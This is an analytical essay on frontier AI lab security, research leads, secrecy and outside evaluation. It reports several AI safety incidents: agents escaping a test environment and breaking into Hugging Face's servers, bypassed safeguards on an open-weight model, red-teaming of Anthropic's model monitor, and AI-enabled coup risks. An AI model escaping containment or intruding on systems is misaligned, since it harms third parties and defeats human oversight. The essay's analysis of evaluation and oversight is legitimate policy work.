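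The agreement had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December, each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same, according to Reuters' account of the meeting in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also set January dates for board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026) notes that a company faces no penalty for missing a date.

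An audit of model safety does not have to examine whether anyone could steal the model. A company could pass by showing that its chatbot refuses dangerous requests, even if dozens of people could copy the weights. The January standards may specify whether audits must cover the security of weights and research secrets. They come a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so companies may choose their auditors before knowing exactly what the work involves.

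If security is included, an auditor could do several things that RAND apparently could not:

- Count the copies of the weights and the people who can reach them, and compare the totals with the lab's own records.
- Read the caveats that Anthropic redacted.
- Check a sample of past access requests to see whether the second person really reviewed them.
- Try to send a large dummy file out of the protected systems and measure how long the security team takes to react.

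Access of this kind has already proved useful at Anthropic. With the company's permission, a METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking its system for monitoring its own models and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. A reviewer who had only read a description of the system would probably have missed them. Anthropic had fixed some of them by August.

Most outside reviewers have had much less information. When METR later assessed the August report's section on misbehaving models, its staff relied solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic has since given METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture "employee-like access" to its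 models, Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. That is a large improvement, though access to models is different from access to the systems that protect their weights.

Even if an auditor's hackers make ten independent attempts to steal a dummy file and all ten fail, their true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 5% would take 59 failures in a row. These figures apply only to attackers about as good as the auditor's team, which would probably fall in OC3, and no audit firm can imitate an attacker with a thousand people, several years and a billion dollars.

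An audit's value also depends on the standard the auditor uses. Anthropic has tried to align its security with SOC 2 Type 2, a common type of audit in which an accountant tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. The audited company largely defines those controls itself, so a lab that excludes state attackers from the threats it defends against could pass every test and still be vulnerable to them. An auditor hired at the end of December would also need until well into 2027 to observe the controls over several months.

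The choice of auditor is also a problem because the company pays the firm that judges it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, described a "giant loophole" in the accord and asked who would audit the auditors. Her company sells accredited AI audits, so she would gain from stricter rules about who may do them. Her question is still a good one because few firms have experience with both state-level security and the systems that train AI models. A lab could meet the December deadline with an auditor that has experience in neither.

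## How long a research lead lasts once secrets leak

A lab can stay ahead even if its secrets leak, as long as it keeps making new discoveries fast enough. Its lead depends on how much faster it works than outsiders and how soon they learn what it has found.

### A steady leak

Suppose a lab's research runs at *a* times the outside pace, and every insight reaches outsiders *d* months after the lab finds it, whether through theft, departing staff or the outputs of products. (These letters are unrelated to the ones in the earlier formula for the lead.) Outsiders then know what the lab knew *d* months ago. Since then, the lab has done work that would take them *a* times as long:

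lead, in months of outsiders' own research = *a* × *d*

With *a* = 3 and *d* = 4, outsiders are four months behind the lab. If the leaks stopped today, outsiders would need 12 months of their own research to reach the point where the lab is now. While the leaks continue, they stay four months behind, however fast the lab works.

How much a four-month lead is worth depends on what the lab uses it for. The lab's research has become three times as fast, so its own agents can do 12 months' worth of alignment research before outsiders learn what the lab knows now. Repairing widely used software speeds up much less, because hospitals and factories still have to test and install each update. A nine-month repair programme therefore doesn't fit into the four months.

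The value of *a* is uncertain. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the previous pace compares the company with its own past. Outsiders have become faster too, since they can rent or download strong models. If a lab and its rivals once worked at the same pace, and the lab now works at three times that pace and the rivals at one and a half times, *a* is only 2. In a four-month delay, the lab then does as much research as its rivals would do in eight months.

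Outsiders also need time to turn an insight into a model. If their knowledge trails the lab's by four months and training a model takes them two, their models trail by six.

### A single complete theft

Now suppose nothing leaks until a thief copies all the lab's code and documents in one night. The lead in knowledge drops to zero. In the following month, the lab does three months' worth of research at the outside pace and the thief does one, so the lead regrows by two:

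lead *t* months after the theft = (*a* − 1) × *t*

The lab would regain a 12-month lead in six months, assuming the thief can't come back. A spy who stays in place would keep leaking secrets after the first theft.

A lab takes longer to rebuild its lead if the thief also has the weights of the model that does the research, because the thief's own research then speeds up. Each month, the lead grows back by the difference between the lab's pace and the thief's.

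| What the thief has | Thief's pace | Lead regained each month | Time to regain 12 months' worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insights only | 1 | 2 | 6 months |
| Weights too, but few chips | 2 | 1 | 12 months |
| Weights and more chips | 2.5 | 0.5 | 24 months |
| Weights and as many chips as the lab | 3 | 0 | Never |

The last row is too pessimistic if the lab soon replaces the stolen model with a better one, since *a* would then rise above 3. Whether a lab's pace can keep rising is an open question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) examines when AI research would keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and researchers. For that to happen, AI must take over research tasks fast enough that the remaining human work doesn't hold up progress, and the research each chip yields must rise fast enough to make up for spreading the same computing power over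 more tasks.

Tadepalli estimated a return for each of these, which must exceed 1 for the acceleration to sustain itself. His estimates were 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for research per chip, the latter with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. Acceleration sustained itself in 49% of his simulations. In those cases, a lab that had recovered from a theft would keep pulling further ahead. In the others, the lab would slow down as ideas became harder to find, and a thief working through easier problems might catch up. The calculation leaves out the chips needed for training and experiments, so a shortage of those could stop the acceleration even if both returns exceed 1.

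### What a lead is worth in computing power

How much twelve months of research is worth depends on how fast methods improve. The eight-month halving time mentioned earlier comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024).

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated a similar rate from more recent prices. They found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen five- to tenfold a year. To isolate the contribution of better methods, they looked only at open models, to exclude the effects of competition between sellers, and divided out the falling price of hardware. This left a gain of about threefold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold, based on a 2024 study.

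At a threefold annual rate, a lab with a lead worth 12 months of outside research needs a third of the computing power outsiders need for the same result. At the ends of the range, it needs half or a sixth. Outsiders with enough extra chips can therefore match or beat the lab despite having worse methods.

*Lock Down the Labs*, part of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted that algorithmic breakthroughs would soon matter more than a computing cluster 10 or 100 times larger. At a threefold annual rate, a tenfold advantage equals about 25 months of outside research, and a hundredfold advantage about 50. A lab with *a* = 3 would have to keep its insights secret for about eight months to match the tenfold cluster and 17 months to match the hundredfold one. The prediction is plausible for the tenfold cluster, but for the hundredfold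 cluster it requires much longer secrecy or insights far better than the historical average.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed well-known improvements from small models one at a time and measured how much more computing power training then took. Most of the improvements cut the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. Their combined gain was smaller than the product of their separate gains, so a thief that already has good techniques gets less from stolen ones.

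Switching from an older architecture to the transformer cut the computing power needed to reach a modest level of performance by a factor of 7.9, and a higher level by a factor of 29. That switch and a better balance between model size and training data made up 88% of the progress the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both become more valuable as training runs grow, although the figures for large models are extrapolated from very small ones. If the pattern holds, stealing an insight of this kind helps a rival with a large data centre much more than it helps a small group.

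### How far behind outsiders are

The best public evidence on how far outsiders trail compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, which customers can use but not copy. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. The strongest open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, only because 29 days had passed.

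Epoch AI measured how far open models trailed frontier models on its own index of general ability, averaging the gap over every day from January to late May 2026. It counted an open model as having caught up if its score was too close to the frontier model's to tell them apart. Other comparisons, including Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), cover cyberattack skills. *How far behind are open models?* separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

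| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Raschka | The same, for the best American open model | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI | Cyber skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
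| Barry | Cyber skills of GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The estimated lag depends heavily on the definition of catching up. Epoch AI's figure rises from four months to six if the open model has to score strictly higher. The private tests probably measure the lag more accurately, because developers can tune a model to do well on questions they have seen.

The gap to open models also overstates a lab's lead over its closest rivals. In Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's best model scored 159 in May, Google's 157 and Anthropic's 156, while the best open model scored 152. Measurement uncertainty could account for the differences between the three companies. A lab that wants to keep its research from everyone else has to stay ahead of these rivals too, and its public lead over them may be only weeks.

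### Leads that release dates hide

All these comparisons start when a closed model goes on sale, so they leave out the time it spent inside the lab. Correcting for this requires knowing how long the leading lab held its model back (*h*) and how long the follower held back the model that matched it (*f*).

true lead = measured gap + *h* − *f*

If two labs release comparable models three months apart, but the leading lab held its model for five months before release and the follower held its model for one, the true lead is seven months. If the follower held its model longer than the leader did, the measured gap would overstate the lead. Leading labs more often have reasons to wait, such as safety testing or keeping an advantage, so the public figures probably understate their leads. Epoch AI gives the same warning, since it can't score models that labs never release. For OpenAI's o1, the public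 gap was 130 days, but the lead may have been closer to 14 months.

The public gap also provides some evidence about leaks. Suppose the leading labs worked twice as fast as outsiders and nothing leaked. Outsiders would need a month to cover what a lab covers in half a month, so they would fall half a month further behind every month. After eight months, the gap would have grown by four months. The public gap has not grown anything like that fast. Epoch AI's average was three months for the period from 2023 to October 2025 and four months in early 2026, while AISI found that the gap in cyber skills had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025.

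Leaks could explain this, but so could faster research outside the labs or a growing lead that exists only in unreleased models. The public figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows how quickly a lead can run out. Anthropic thought the model's hacking skills were too dangerous for general release and gave it only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after the announcement, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that the Chinese company Z.ai had released an open-weight model that could also build complete attacks on its own. Simple techniques got past the Z.ai model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests.

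Those five months were useful, but finding a flaw early isn't enough if users get the fix late. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users.

### Why stolen knowledge needs chips

A rival that steals a training recipe still needs enough computing capacity to run it, which can be a large obstacle. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of China's biggest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They used the cooling equipment visible on the roofs to estimate how much power the chips could draw, and Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. They put the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest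 AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much.

A training run that takes one month on Colossus 2 would take about 14 months at the Chinese site. A stolen recipe that halves the computing power needed would cut this to about seven months. The thief would still finish about six months after a lab that started at the same time and used the old recipe on Colossus 2.

Insights can also make up for scarce hardware. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to DeepSeek, whose models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks despite reportedly using about a tenth of the computing power for training. They attribute this partly to better methods, including distillation. A country short of chips therefore has more reason than most to steal methods that reduce the number of chips it needs.

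Comparing two buildings doesn't show how two countries compare. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. But Chinese companies also use foreign cloud services. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports that this remote access is equivalent to about a million H100s in 2026 and will reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about 12 times the capacity of the site in Inner Mongolia. A company could rent some of this capacity to train a model with a stolen recipe, and the cloud provider would probably notice nothing unusual.

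A shortage of chips is an even weaker defence against other leading American labs, which have very large data centres of their own. They may need only a short explanation from a new colleague.

### When a rival finds the same thing

Security cannot stop rivals from finding the same idea on their own, so how much a lab gains by preventing leaks depends on how soon they would find it.

Suppose that each month an insight has a 10% chance of leaking to rivals and a separate 20% chance that a rival discovers it independently. On average, it stays exclusive for about three and a half months. Perfect security would extend that to five months, a gain of about six weeks. If the chance of rediscovery is only 2% a month, perfect security extends the average from eight and a half months to 50.

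A lab should therefore spend most on protecting insights that rivals are unlikely to find, such as the result of a very expensive experiment or an idea that contradicts what most researchers believe. It gains much less by protecting the obvious next step. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect some innovations to stay exclusive for only weeks and others for years. Faster research shortens these times if rivals' agents explore the same ideas.

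### The atomic bomb and public-key cryptography

The Soviet atomic bomb is the best-known case of espionage shortening a technological lead. In June 1945, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The United States tested that design in July. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy of it.

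In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the intelligence, so spying saved it roughly two years. In 1951, the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had put the gain at 18 months or more. Such estimates depend on guesses about what Soviet physicists would have done without the American design. Those physicists were very capable, and in 1951 they tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design.

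The Soviet Union had the bomb's design from the start but still needed four years, mainly because it had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. Chips are the comparable constraint for AI. The comparison is less comforting for an AI lab because a data centre takes far less time to build than a nuclear industry, and many thieves already have data centres. Thieves can also copy a model's weights, which are a finished product, whereas a spy could not copy a finished bomb.

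The American government also overestimated its lead. In July 1948, the CIA thought the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb was mid-1953, almost four years after the Soviets actually tested one. A lab that doesn't know what a rival has stolen could make the same mistake.

The British intelligence agency GCHQ lost its lead in public-key cryptography without any known leak. The technique lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key, and much of the internet's security depends on it. In 1970, James Ellis of GCHQ described how this was possible, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. GCHQ did not release Ellis's account, *The History of Non-Secret Encryption*, until 1997.

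By then the secret had long been worthless, because Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had published the idea in 1976 and three researchers at MIT had found essentially Cocks's method in 1977. GCHQ kept its secret for 27 years, but its lead lasted only about six years for the idea and four for the practical method. It also made little use of either while it was ahead.

Few people outside governments worked on cryptography in the early 1970s. Thousands of researchers now look for better ways to train AI models, with agents to help them, so an AI lab should expect others to rediscover its findings much sooner.

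### A forecast from April 2025

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) tried to combine these factors to estimate how well American and Chinese labs would protect their weights and secrets through 2027. It accompanied *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about a race to build superhuman AI. Enough time has passed to check some of the security forecast's estimates.

| What Dean expected | The position in early December 2026 |
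|---|---|
| Leading American labs move from level 2 to level 3 for weights during 2026 | People familiar with OpenAI and Anthropic put both at or just below level 3 |
| The United States stays about six months ahead internally | The best Chinese open model is about three months behind in public, and the internal lead is unknown |
| China starts merging its AI companies into one national project around mid-2026 | Moonshot and Z.ai still release competing models |
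| Small but important secrets remain easy to steal through 2026 | OpenAI found a hidden recorder in a conference room |
| China steals the weights of the leading American model in early 2027 | Not yet due |

Dean was mostly right about security levels, though his definitions differ somewhat from RAND's. His level 3, for instance, requires a 95% chance of stopping a theft of the weights within two months. He was wrong, or at least early, about a Chinese national project. The recorder fits his view of office security, but nobody has shown that it captured technical secrets or that a foreign state was behind it.

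Dean's estimate of how many insiders leak secrets is harder to check. He assumed that about 2,000 employees of the leading American lab would have access to its most important recent insights in 2026, and that up to 1% of them, or 20 people, would be passing secrets to China. He based the starting rate of 0.5% on the number of spies in the Manhattan Project.

Twenty well-placed spies could probably pass on most important insights within weeks, so *d* would be close to zero. China could then trail by six months only if it lacked the chips to use what it learned, or needed that long to build models with it. If Dean was right about the spies, stricter vetting would do little to preserve the American lead until the lab had found nearly all of them.

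He also understated how easily insights can leak. He compared stealing one kilobyte of key insights with stealing two terabytes of weights and said the weights were about a million times larger, but they are two billion times larger.

The most important prediction is that a leading model's weights will be stolen in early 2027. Dean expected the US government to discover the theft within a month, far sooner than Google discovered Linwei Ding's uploads.

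## What secrecy costs research and outside oversight

Tighter security can lengthen a lab's lead by keeping secrets from spies, but it can also shorten that lead by keeping them from colleagues who could have built on them. The same rules can stop the lab from sharing safety findings and leave evaluators and governments unable to check its work.

### Lost speed

Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from several projects, and dividing work into compartments makes this harder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect ISL1 and ISL2 to be only a small burden, but think ISL4 and ISL5 would probably reshape how a lab operates. They also expect protecting insights to conflict with productivity more than protecting weights does, because it restricts much more of daily work.

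No AI lab seems to have published a measurement of how much secrecy slows its research, and the evidence from other fields is patchy. General Leslie Groves strictly compartmentalised the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress in 1945 that this had delayed the work by about 18 months, because scientists in different compartments had each held part of an answer. Groves thought the rules had made people more efficient by keeping them on their own jobs. Neither man was a neutral judge, since Szilard had fought the rules that Groves imposed.

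Richard Feynman's experience at Los Alamos suggests how much secrecy can slow research. He took over a group of young technicians who ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers were for, and who had solved three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to tell them about the bomb, they solved nine in three months, or nine times as many per month. Motivation alone doesn't explain the difference, because they had also found a way to run several problems at once. But Feynman thought they had started inventing better methods because they understood the work.

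Physical separation also makes collaboration less likely. Christian Catalini found in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (2018) that when asbestos removal forced laboratories on a Paris campus to move, those that ended up in the same place became more than three times as likely to do research together. ISL5 would do the reverse by putting the most sensitive compartments in separate buildings. A lab could lose less collaboration than the Paris result suggests because it can order two teams to work together, but only if someone knows that they should.

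### When a security measure pays

A measure pays if it saves more lead than its slowdown costs. Under a steady leak, the lead in months of outside research is *a* × *d*, where *a* is the lab's pace relative to outsiders and *d* is the delay before they learn what it knows. If a measure slows research by a fraction *s* and lengthens the delay to *d′*, it pays when

*a*(1 − *s*) × *d′* > *a* × *d*, or more simply *d′* > *d* / (1 − *s*)

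The lab's pace cancels out. The table shows what this requires of a lab whose insights now leak after four months.

| Slowdown | Delay needed to break even | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.2 months | About 6 days |
| 20% | 5 months | 1 month |
| 50% | 8 months | 4 months |

Banning USB drives probably slows research by much less than 5%, so it is worthwhile even if it delays the average leak by only a few days. A measure that halves the lab's pace has to double the time before the average leak to be worthwhile.

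Security can delay rivals only until they find an insight themselves. In the earlier example, where rivals had a 20% chance of doing so each month, perfect security kept the insight exclusive for five months instead of three and a half, which would justify slowing the lab's research by at most 29%. If rivals had only a 2% chance each month, it would justify a slowdown of up to 83%. Strict rules therefore make sense for a few unusual insights that rivals are unlikely to find soon, but a lab that applies them to everything will probably lose more than it gains.

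A lab can accept a larger slowdown if it needs calendar time rather than more research. Repairing widely used software, for example, depends on how many months pass before attackers catch up.

Competition may stop a lab from adopting even a measure that passes this test. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even against the country's greatest adversaries, AsiaOne reported. Security doesn't slow a competitor that isn't stealing. If two American labs work at the same pace and one slows down by 20%, it falls 2.4 months of work behind the other in a year.

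DePue's claim is too strong as a general rule, since OpenAI reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work four months after he left. But OpenAI was responding to problems it already had. A legal requirement would make it easier for labs to act earlier, because every American lab would slow down together, though it would not bind their competitors abroad.

### Safety findings that also make models stronger

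Secrecy can also keep other labs from learning how to make their models safer. A lab could in principle publish only its safety findings, but the same technique often makes models both safer and more capable.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the clearest example. People choose the better of two answers from a model. A second model learns to predict their choices, and further training steers the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. The method helps with the safety problem that people often can't define good behaviour in a formula, even when they can recognise it. Partly for that reason, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017. In 2022, OpenAI reported that the method had made its language models more truthful and less likely to produce toxic text.

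The same training made the models much more useful. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters. The method became a central part of ChatGPT.

A lab that discovered this method today could not publish the safety part alone. The same training on people's choices teaches a model to refuse requests for weapons and to follow ordinary instructions, so a rival could use it for either. Even if the lab announced only that human feedback reduces harmful answers, rivals would learn what to try. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method, argued in 2023 that it had sped up AI progress only slightly, because companies would soon have made useful chatbots in other ways. If he is right, publishing it did little harm. But a lab has to decide whether to publish before it knows what rivals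 would have done otherwise.

The Manhattan Project had a similar problem at its Oak Ridge uranium plant. Workers there didn't know that too much enriched uranium in one place could start a chain reaction, because the physics was part of the bomb secret. A visitor from Los Alamos noticed that they were storing it dangerously. The army was reluctant to tell them why, but Richard Feynman, on instructions from the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, said that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless they were told. The army gave in, and engineers redesigned the plant. But Oak Ridge was on the same side as Los Alamos, while an AI lab would be explaining its methods to competitors.

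Some safety findings, such as a test for deception or a report that a model cheated on its tasks, are easier to share because a lab can publish them without describing how it trained the model. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models so it could assess the risk of agents misbehaving inside the companies. METR's staff wrote in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, apart from exceptions they noted, the companies had removed nothing important to the conclusions.

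When METR assessed the speed of Anthropic's research that autumn, the company redacted most of the best evidence. METR said it was hard even to describe some of the redactions without revealing what they covered. Evidence that a model misbehaves mainly embarrasses its maker, but evidence of how fast a lab is improving its models may also help rivals improve theirs. Faster research may therefore be the hardest development for a lab to document in public, although it is one of those outsiders most need to know about.

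### What an evaluator saw that the public did not

Anthropic's August risk report shows why private access matters. The public version said the acceleration from AI was "not yet" a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

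A reader of the public version would not have learned how close Anthropic's central estimate was to two, although the wording wasn't false and Anthropic thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator who had seen only the public report would have had much less basis for saying that the threshold might have been crossed.

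### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Employees who work with evaluators can be disciplined under rules against leaks. On 1 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three of its safety staff, allegedly for passing confidential material to an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). The three were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

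The dispute followed an incident that OpenAI had revealed in July. A group of its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

In an open letter on 8 October, the researchers denied mishandling sensitive information. Korbak said OpenAI had told him it fired him for the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on making sure AI models can still be monitored. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

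OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called these a breach of trust and said the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details, as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported.

The two accounts could overlap. Someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still send it a document that the company has not approved for sharing. Outsiders don't know what the three shared, so they can't judge whether anyone broke a rule, how clear the rule was or whether dismissal was proportionate. The researchers also wrote that the company's statements had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". That could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct, because employees who don't know exactly what the three did wrong will probably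 tell evaluators less than they are allowed to.

OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024 with Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later wrote *Situational Awareness*. He said the company fired him for leaking after he sent three outside researchers a document on safety and security with sensitive material removed. He had also warned the board that OpenAI was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI said it did not fire him over those warnings.

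### Whom a whistleblower can tell

American law protects some disclosures, but probably few of those that matter here. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, people can't be held liable under trade secret law for revealing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do it solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The Act doesn't protect them from losing their job, and many dangerous decisions in AI research break no law.

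SB 53, which California passed in 2025, goes further for employees responsible for managing the most serious risks. It bars large developers from punishing these employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The list does not include outside evaluators such as METR, so a researcher who tells METR more than the employer allows may have no protection, even if the warning is correct.

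Every confidentiality agreement could name a few outside bodies that signatories may inform, and require those bodies to protect what they receive. This would be better than a right to disclose information to anyone, which would be hard to reconcile with security because a spy could claim to be a whistleblower. METR, an evaluator, already sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality and uses codenames for unreleased models, so an evaluator can handle secrets with some of the care expected of a lab.

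### Terms for evaluators inside the labs

The labs' main answer to the oversight problem is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from the nonprofit Apollo Research, argues that tests on finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Evaluators who only receive a finished model also can't see whether the company's monitoring covers all its internal uses.

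Anthropic started giving METR such access in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets about computing power and training. Anthropic instead shows the evidence to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the terms.

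OpenAI announced its own programme a month later, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on a secure workspace, discussions with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and the timing of publication. Apollo Research described its own terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce did so in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

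| Assessor and lab | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company equipment and tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic has no veto, but can redact within set categories and decides what belongs in them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, covering training, tests and internal use within agreed limits | Public reports, with the right to explain the limits of the work |
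| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff on site for six weeks, reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | Findings for the company and the public |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that their terms fell short of Altman's pledge.

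OpenAI has a security reason to limit evaluators' access, because each evaluator is another person who could leak. The added risk depends on how many people already know the secret. At the earlier assumed risk of 1% per person per year, adding six evaluators to a group of 200 raises the chance of a leak by less than one percentage point. Adding them to a group of five roughly doubles it, from 5% to more than 10%. The risk of leaks is therefore a weak reason to keep evaluators from logs and test results that hundreds of employees can read. A lab can let evaluators see most of what its research staff already see at little extra risk, and withhold the exact recipe that only five people know.

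Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, pointed out that repeating a test may require access to a model's weights. A hardened interface could let evaluators run the model without copying it, but it would limit which tests they could repeat.

The companies also pay for some of this scrutiny. Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, but acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) noted that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. The company aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support them. Until then, each lab largely decides how closely outsiders can examine it.

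### Power that nobody outside can check

If a lab kept all its research to itself and worked at three times the outside pace, its lead would grow by 24 months of outside research every year. If it used its best models only internally, the public might not know.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, warns that a company in this position could accumulate disproportionate power without anyone noticing. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a more extreme danger. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. A small group with exclusive access to very capable models might need far fewer of them.

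Advocates of defence-style secrecy worry more about who gets the research if it leaks. A foreign government that steals a lab's best model gains the same power, perhaps with no courts or free press to restrain it. Model weights also cannot be recalled once they are published. Aschenbrenner also argues that a lead gives a country room to slow down for safety, which it could not risk if a rival were only weeks behind. Secrecy does not have to exclude all oversight, since American congressional committees and inspectors general already examine classified weapons and intelligence programmes.

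Their opponents can point out that such oversight has sometimes worked badly. In 1943, the secretary of war persuaded Harry Truman, who was leading a Senate investigation of war spending, to stop asking about a plant the army was building to produce plutonium. Truman got his first full briefing on the atomic bomb in April 1945, almost two weeks after he became president. Secrecy also keeps knowledge from people who would have made good use of it. During the Second World War, the US government ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret. The economist Daniel Gross found in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019) that these orders reduced and delayed later inventions that built on the secret ones.

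Labs have a strong case for keeping weights and training recipes secret, because outsiders can use them directly. The case is much weaker for facts about what a lab's models can do, how much of its research they perform, and who inside the company can use them without supervision. A lab could tell officials, for example, that agents do half of its research without revealing how it trained them. If such facts would help rivals, the lab can disclose them confidentially. METR has proposed tiers of disclosure to government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries, according to a summary by PulseAugur. METR acknowledged that this could discourage developers from looking for risks they would then have to report.

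Confidential disclosure to a single government department would shift part of the problem to that department without solving it. A lab that needs state help to reach ISL5 would depend on the department for vetting, buildings and permission to operate, and the department's officials might want exclusive use of the models. Legislators from more than one party and an independent evaluator would also need the information, even though each extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

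## Whether a lab can use its research while denying it to others

The case for differential use depends on the five conditions set out at the start: the weights stay inside the lab, the insights stay inside the lab, outsiders can't get the same benefit through access, the lead lasts long enough, and the lab uses that lead for the intended purpose.

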